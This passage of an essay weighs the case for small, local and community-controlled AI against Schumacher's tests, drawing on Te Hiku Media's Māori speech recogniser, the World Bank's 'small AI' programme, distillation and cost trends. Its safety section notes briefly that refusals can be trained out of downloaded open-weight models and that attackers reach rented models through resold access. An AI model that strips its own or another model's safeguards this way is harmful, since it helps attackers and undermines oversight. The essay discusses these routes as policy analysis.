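Schumacher's reply to Kaldor, that expensive equipment loses its advantage when it stands idle, also weakens the case for small AI, because the small machine is more likely to be the idle one. A computer bought to run a model at home and used for an hour a day is idle 96% of the time, while a data centre can share its processors among many customers. This matters for the metals and energy used to make the machine as well as for its price. It matters much less if the model runs on a phone or laptop that the user already owns, so the case for small AI is strongest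 there.

More use isn't always a failure. Schumacher wanted millions of people to have equipment they had never been able to afford, which would surely have increased their total use of materials. *Small AI, Big Results*, a United Nations University blog post, recommends accessible tools for particular tasks because so few people have the infrastructure and expertise that frontier models require. The resource argument for small models is about reducing use, whereas the development argument is about increasing it.

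### Work

Schumacher thought a tool should add to the worker's skill, as a carpet loom does, rather than take over the human part of the work, as a power loom does. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses Ivan Illich to make a similar distinction. It supports "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems, and opposes "agentic AI", autonomous systems that make decisions on people's behalf. Taylor and colleagues are more permissive and would accept agents that are "loyal by design", with a duty to act for a person or a community as a trustee would.

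The critic Evgeny Morozov's language-learning app is a good test case for these ideas. He describes it in a 2024 essay for Boston Review. Morozov did not know how to code, but ChatGPT wrote the program in less than an afternoon. The app connects three AI services to produce stories, with audio, full of the words he keeps forgetting. He can get sixty stories in six languages in fifteen minutes.

This is a carpet loom for Morozov as a language learner, because he still does the learning and has more to practise on, but a programmer might see it as a power loom, since ChatGPT did all the coding. Whether an AI system supports skill therefore depends on whose skill is meant. The system that supported Morozov's learning was also large and rented. His complaint is about ownership. All three services charge fees, one of them $99 a month, and he compares this to a landowner charging admission to a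 field where people used to pick up useful stones.

Making the model smaller would not protect the worker. A small translation model can replace a translator's draft as completely as a large one, and it may do so in more offices because it costs less. A specialised system may not protect the worker either, even if it leaves the rest of the job alone, as advocates of tool AI could argue. The power loom was also specialised, and it took over the task that weavers were paid for.

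The better reply is that weavers who owned a power loom together could have decided how to use it and who would gain from it. The work argument then depends on the control argument and gives little support to smallness by itself.

### Locality

Diez (2026) argues in *Distributed Intelligence at the Bioregional Scale* that centralized AI repeats an old industrial pattern. Companies take data out of a place, process it thousands of kilometres away and sell it back as a service. He wants small open models on low-power computers in towns and villages, where they could process readings from local sensors. Residents would keep their data and share code and methods with other places. Kostakis and Tympas describe the same division of labour, in which people share designs and software worldwide but make heavy things nearby. Their main AI example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand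 that trained a model for its own language.

Diez argues for keeping computation local because remote servers lack local context and people lose access to them when networks or power grids fail. The second reason is stronger, because during a power cut a village with its own electricity will find a mediocre model that works offline more useful than an excellent one it can't reach.

A serious objection to the first reason is that a general model learns from many languages and subjects at once, and what it learns from one can help with another. A small community may have too little text or speech to train an equally good model by itself. Neither Kostakis and Tympas nor Taylor and colleagues report a test in which a local model served a community better than a general one.

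A community can partly answer this objection by starting with a general model and training it further on local material. It may also prefer to keep control of its recordings rather than give them to a company, even if the company would make a better model. This choice is legitimate, but people who make it should know that they may be giving up some quality.

### The three tests

Papers differ on which models count as small. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) defines a small model relative to the larger model it is compared with. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) uses the word for models that run well on a phone, usually with around 3 billion parameters and sometimes up to 7 billion. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million, less than a tenth of that 7 billion.

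Schumacher's tests avoid this problem because they concern whether people can afford a technology and what they can do with it. The table applies these tests to three ways of getting AI.

| Schumacher's test | Rented frontier model | Downloaded open-weight model | Community-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap enough for almost everyone | Cheap to use for people in rich countries, impossible for almost anyone to own | Often free to download, but the most capable ones need expensive computers | Can be cheap for members, but someone has to pay for training and upkeep |
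| Suited to small-scale use | One person can use it, on the company's terms and with a connection | Yes, on a single machine and without a connection | Yes for a narrow task, such as one language; much harder for general use |
| Compatible with creative work | Depends on the task and on who sets it | The same, though users can adapt the model | The same, though members can decide together which work to leave to people |

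The first test is the hardest to apply, because the price of using AI is so different from the price of owning it. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, puts subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. Someone who earns $2,000 a year would spend 12% of their income on the cheapest plan and more than all of it on the most expensive. An open-weight model can cost nothing, and Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, had one working on a laptop in about five minutes. But the laptop costs money, and Ackerman warns that getting close to frontier ability takes specialised hardware or a lot of very expensive memory. The best versions of the new machines for local AI have 128 gigabytes of memory.

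In a rich country, such a machine probably still costs well under a year's wages, which was Schumacher's limit for the cost of a workplace. In a poor country, it could cost several years' wages. A small model on an ordinary phone is much closer to his £100-technology.

The downloaded model has its clearest advantage on the second test. The columns hardly differ on the third, because creativity depends more on how people organise their work than on which model they use.

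### Small, local and community-controlled

A model can be small, local or under its users' control without being the other two, but people who argue for small AI often write as if small models were all three.

A small model can still depend on a large company. Many small models are compressed versions of large ones, so whoever builds the large model has already shaped the small one. A company can also keep a small model in its own data centre and rent it out like any other. Even a program on someone's own computer may not be local in any important sense. Morozov's app is on his laptop but stops working if any of the three services cuts him off. In *Small is Beautiful… But is it still relevant?* (Gregory, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023), Bronwen Morgan warns that large technology companies have learned to imitate small, distributed organisation while keeping control through their algorithms.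 The personal computer is an earlier example of how easily that can happen.

Common ownership doesn't require small size, either. Garrido-Merchán divides AI into layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and points out that people can hold any of them in common. A cooperative could own its data and model but still rent processors from a company, which could then raise the price. In the BigScience project, researchers used a public grant of supercomputer time to train openly licensed large language models. Those models were neither small nor local, but they depended much less on a single company than many small models do.

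Schumacher might not have objected. Dan Gregory, who calls the title of "Small Is Beautiful" dangerously misleading, notes that the book ends on ownership, not size. According to Tim Crabtree, Schumacher thought small firms could stay in private hands, while a medium-sized one could follow Scott Bader, a company with a form of common ownership. The largest would either become public property or issue matching shares to the government whenever they sold shares to raise money, with the dividends replacing tax. For a frontier AI company, which raises enormous sums from investors, that would be a far more radical change than competition from a model that runs on a laptop.

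## What small AI has shown in practice, to December 2026

### Te Hiku Media

Kostakis and Tympas cite Te Hiku Media as evidence that community-controlled AI is already viable. The radio station belongs to five Māori tribes and is based in Kaitaia, a poor town in the far north of New Zealand. In 2016 its staff set out to interview native Māori speakers in their nineties. They wanted a transcript beside each recording so that learners could look up words, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. A computer could transcribe the recordings only after learning from many hours of transcribed speech, which the station didn't have.

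According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Te Hiku chose sentences that covered all the sounds of the Māori language and asked people to read them aloud, so every recording came with its text. It offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings and promised speakers that they would still own their audio. In ten days, some 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. The average was roughly seven minutes per person, though one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. A data scientist on the project thought only a Māori organisation could have got such a response.

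Te Hiku adapted its first speech recogniser from an open-source model by the Mozilla Foundation, and it was 86% accurate. Te Hiku later switched to a design from the chipmaker Nvidia, and it trains its models on its own machines in Kaitaia. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and that the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) fell from 27% to 10%. Nvidia's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a vendor's account, gives 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori with English.

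The model has about 120 million parameters, a thirteenth as many as Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes a protest from Te Hiku's team, who asked who had given OpenAI permission. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) reports a claim by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, that its tools recognise Māori better than those of the big technology companies.

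That claim rests mainly on a test that Te Hiku built itself from interviews, radio and community meetings. The model got worse on a public test of sentences read aloud while it improved on the elders' speech. Te Hiku cares most about the elders' speech, so this may be the right trade-off, but someone dictating a formal letter might choose differently.

An episode from 2024 is better evidence for community control than any accuracy figure. Te Hiku's engineers had trained a new version of their model that lost less text when the speaker changed and had a lower overall error rate. But the language specialists noticed that it had started to misspell the local dialect. People in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new model turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. Te Hiku held back the release, though a company that looked only at the average error rate would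 probably have gone ahead. The engineers suspected 930 hours of English that they had added to the training data, and they fixed the problem with about 90 hours of regional Māori recordings and over 500 hours of synthetic speech.

The data licence has been less successful. It grants access only to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent and pass any benefits back to Māori people. By 2022 no other organisation had used it, and nobody was sure it was enforceable. Te Hiku has had more success negotiating directly. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ opened its archive to Te Hiku for training, on condition that nobody profits from the access and Te Hiku doesn't rebroadcast the recordings.

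Te Hiku now runs an online transcription service and lets other developers use its language tools. Its published accuracy figures have not changed for some time, and Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) still gives 92% and 82%. Funding may become a problem, because the government grant behind the work was for seven years from 2020. Harley (2025), in *Teaching the machines to speak*, reports that Jones hopes for a network of small, renewable-powered computing centres that Indigenous people own and run.

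Jones and Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, also expected to need the big companies eventually, because people want their language on the phones they already have. Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, has already worked with Google to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*).

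Speech recognition has been less successful in other languages. *Where Are We at with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* tested 37 local and commercial systems on clear recordings in Bambara, a language of Mali, and the best got 47% of the words wrong. For Irish, Raj (2026), in *BlasBench*, found that Whisper made more errors than there were words to recognise, because it added so many words that weren't in the recordings. But narrow training carried over poorly to new recordings. When Raj moved from one set of Irish recordings to another, error rates rose by 33 to 43 percentage points for models specially trained on the first set, compared with 7 to 10 points for models trained on a great many languages. Te Hiku's success therefore owes a lot to its archive, its specialists and the trust of its speakers, and a community without them can't expect the same from a small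 model.

### The World Bank's small AI

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for low-cost, task-specific tools that work on ordinary devices and with weak connections. It took up the idea in the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), published that November, which called on governments to invest in connectivity, computing power, local data and digital skills. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, made small AI part of a general strategy for poor countries with three steps:

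1. Adopt: use AI products that already exist.
2. Adapt: fit them to local languages, data and institutions, for example by adding local soil and crop records to an app that advises farmers when to sow.
3. Advance: build frontier systems, which only a few countries can afford.

The Bank expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting AI, and it has good examples of AI performing poorly without adaptation. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

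Schumacher would have recognised much of this. In a World Bank press release (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers". But the Bank doesn't cite Schumacher among the sources for its definition of small AI, and its aim differs from his. It wants countries to advance towards the frontier over time, so it treats small AI as a way into the larger industry, which it does not propose to limit.

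The Bank's best-documented case is Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel and colleagues, 2024) studied about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. All the pupils had their normal lessons, and those in some schools also used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. The Rori users' scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations more than the other pupils' scores, a difference the Bank equates to nearly a full year of learning. Rori cost about $5 per pupil.

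This is a large effect for the money, but the study compared schools, and there were only 11 of them. The pupils with Rori also got an extra hour of mathematics every week, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hour rather than the AI. Polak's test for the treadle pump was whether families would pay for it, and a cost of $5 doesn't show that they would pay for Rori.

In Kenya, a randomised trial across 40 health facilities tested PROMPTS, a chatbot for new and expectant mothers. Those with access learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. These results are useful, but they do not show that anyone was healthier.

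Some of the World Bank's other evidence is weaker. It reports that an Indian tool that listens to coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people when screening for tuberculosis. Judging the tool also requires knowing how many healthy people it sent for unnecessary tests, because a tool that flagged everybody would catch every case. The Bank acknowledges the general problem of weak evidence, and calculates that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

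At the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, Paschal Donohoe, made the case for small AI with the example of Indian farmers who need soil analysis in their own language. He argued that India will never have enough experts to visit every small farm. Stan (2026) reports in *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries* that Donohoe thought development that might have taken centuries could now take decades. That is a very big claim to base on pilots like these. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said at the same meetings that governments had to provide electricity and digital infrastructure first.

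### Whose models?

The Bank's definition of small AI includes some very large models. A small model running offline on a phone counts, as does a tool built for a single narrow task. So does a large model in a distant data centre, if people can reach it by voice call or text from a basic phone. One such model, OpenAI's GPT-4, powered an assistant that gave Kenyan traders business advice over WhatsApp. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that the assistant helped traders whose businesses were already doing well but hurt those with weaker businesses.

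The traders got cheap, local advice from a project that was itself an OpenAI customer. The table compares this project with two others that depend on large companies in different ways.

| Project | Whose model | Whose machines | If the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan business assistant | OpenAI's, rented | A data centre's | The assistant stops until someone connects another model |
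| Open-weight model on a laptop | The developer's, downloaded | The user's | It keeps working, without new versions |
| Te Hiku's speech recogniser | Te Hiku's, built with Nvidia's free software | Te Hiku's, with Nvidia chips | It keeps working, but the chips eventually need replacing |

Even a small model that runs entirely on its owner's phone has often been trained on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model (the "teacher") many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the parameters of a second model (the "student") until it gives similar answers. In the simplest version, the training minimises the average of −log p(y|x), where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer and p(y|x) is the probability that the student would produce that answer. The student is usually smaller and much cheaper to run.

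The Chinese company DeepSeek measured how much a small model gains by learning from a larger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, in two ways. The model scored 47% on a hard mathematics contest when it learned by trial and error, and 73% when it learned from the answers of DeepSeek's own R1, which is about twenty times as large. Both scores are old by now, but they show why developers of small models want access to a big one.

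Distillation weakens the claim that small models are an alternative to large ones, since somebody has to pay for the large model that the small one learns from. This matters less for narrow tasks. Te Hiku trained its later models from scratch on its own data, including the voices of its elders, which no large language model could have supplied.

A community that wants a general-purpose model has to wait for a company to release one. The World Bank sees some advantage in this, because poor countries can build on models that others spent billions to build. But it also finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020. If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the existing ones would gradually fall behind newer models.

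### Capability and cost

Small models do best when the task is narrow and someone can check the result. Nuru, an app that runs offline on a phone, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. Small models can also beat larger ones at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Nvidia researchers Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) point out that many of these steps are routine, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to run. They estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls that three open-source agents made to large ones, with the hardest steps still left to a large model. They did not test this by replacing the models. Nvidia sells chips for models of every size, so it would gain if agents became cheaper and more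 common.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is wider. In November 2026 Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. It is a serious general-purpose model, but well short of the best models.

Costs are falling so fast that a gap of some months may not matter for many uses. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and less than 1 cent in two. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months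 later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

This helps a great deal with Schumacher's first test, affordability. The benefit to local AI is less clear, because rented models get cheaper too. A school that can rent a good model for a few dollars a year has little financial reason to buy a computer and maintain its own model. The remaining reasons are control, privacy and working without a connection. Te Hiku, which started from a concern for control, kept developing its own model even though Whisper is free to download.

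### Safety

A company that rents out a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a version that turns out to be dangerous. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot do any of this or recall the copies. Users can also remove the model's refusals with a little further training.

Attackers are already using cheap open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop (November 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with these models or with illicitly resold access to others. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

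The warning counts against both open and rented models, because attackers also get past the controls on rented ones through resold access. It does not give the number of attacks that used each route. But rented models have a real advantage here, because a company can cut off any resold access it finds.

A company that can monitor requests to detect criminals can also read everyone else's. If a few companies control the best models, they can decide who can use them and on what terms, and a fault or bad decision at one of them can affect millions of customers on the same day. Jones and Mahelona did not want to give Te Hiku's recordings of Māori elders to a company that could do as it liked with them, and better monitoring by that company would not have resolved their objection.

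Much of the disagreement goes away for narrow tools. A leaf-disease app is of little use to a hacker, so the argument for monitoring it is weak. A speech recogniser is somewhat more sensitive because it could help someone listen in on a community's conversations, but it can't write a cyberattack on a hospital. The serious danger comes from capable general models. Small size will protect less against that danger as distillation and falling costs make the models that run on ordinary computers more capable. Governments that want to restrict open models should judge them by what they can do and ignore their parameter counts.

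### Has small AI slowed large AI?

There is no sign that small AI is reducing demand for large data centres. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). Its data-centre business brought in about 93% of that, or some $108 billion. The World Bank expects the five largest American builders of AI data centres to spend over $750 billion in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina.

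Small AI is also growing, but much of it is free, so it has no sales figure to compare with these. Nobody knows how fast Nvidia would have grown without small AI. Some customers may have used small models when they would otherwise have rented large ones. If so, the loss was too small to stop Nvidia's revenue from doubling, and Nvidia recovered part of it because developers of small models also buy its chips. Te Hiku, for example, has eight in its building.

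On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

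It is too early to know how much this will slow the industry. Nvidia's record quarter ended before the vote, and a company that can't build in one town can often build in another. But a town's refusal does keep the data centre out of that town, which no small model has done. The opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so they would presumably have voted the same way if the data centre had been meant to run only small models.
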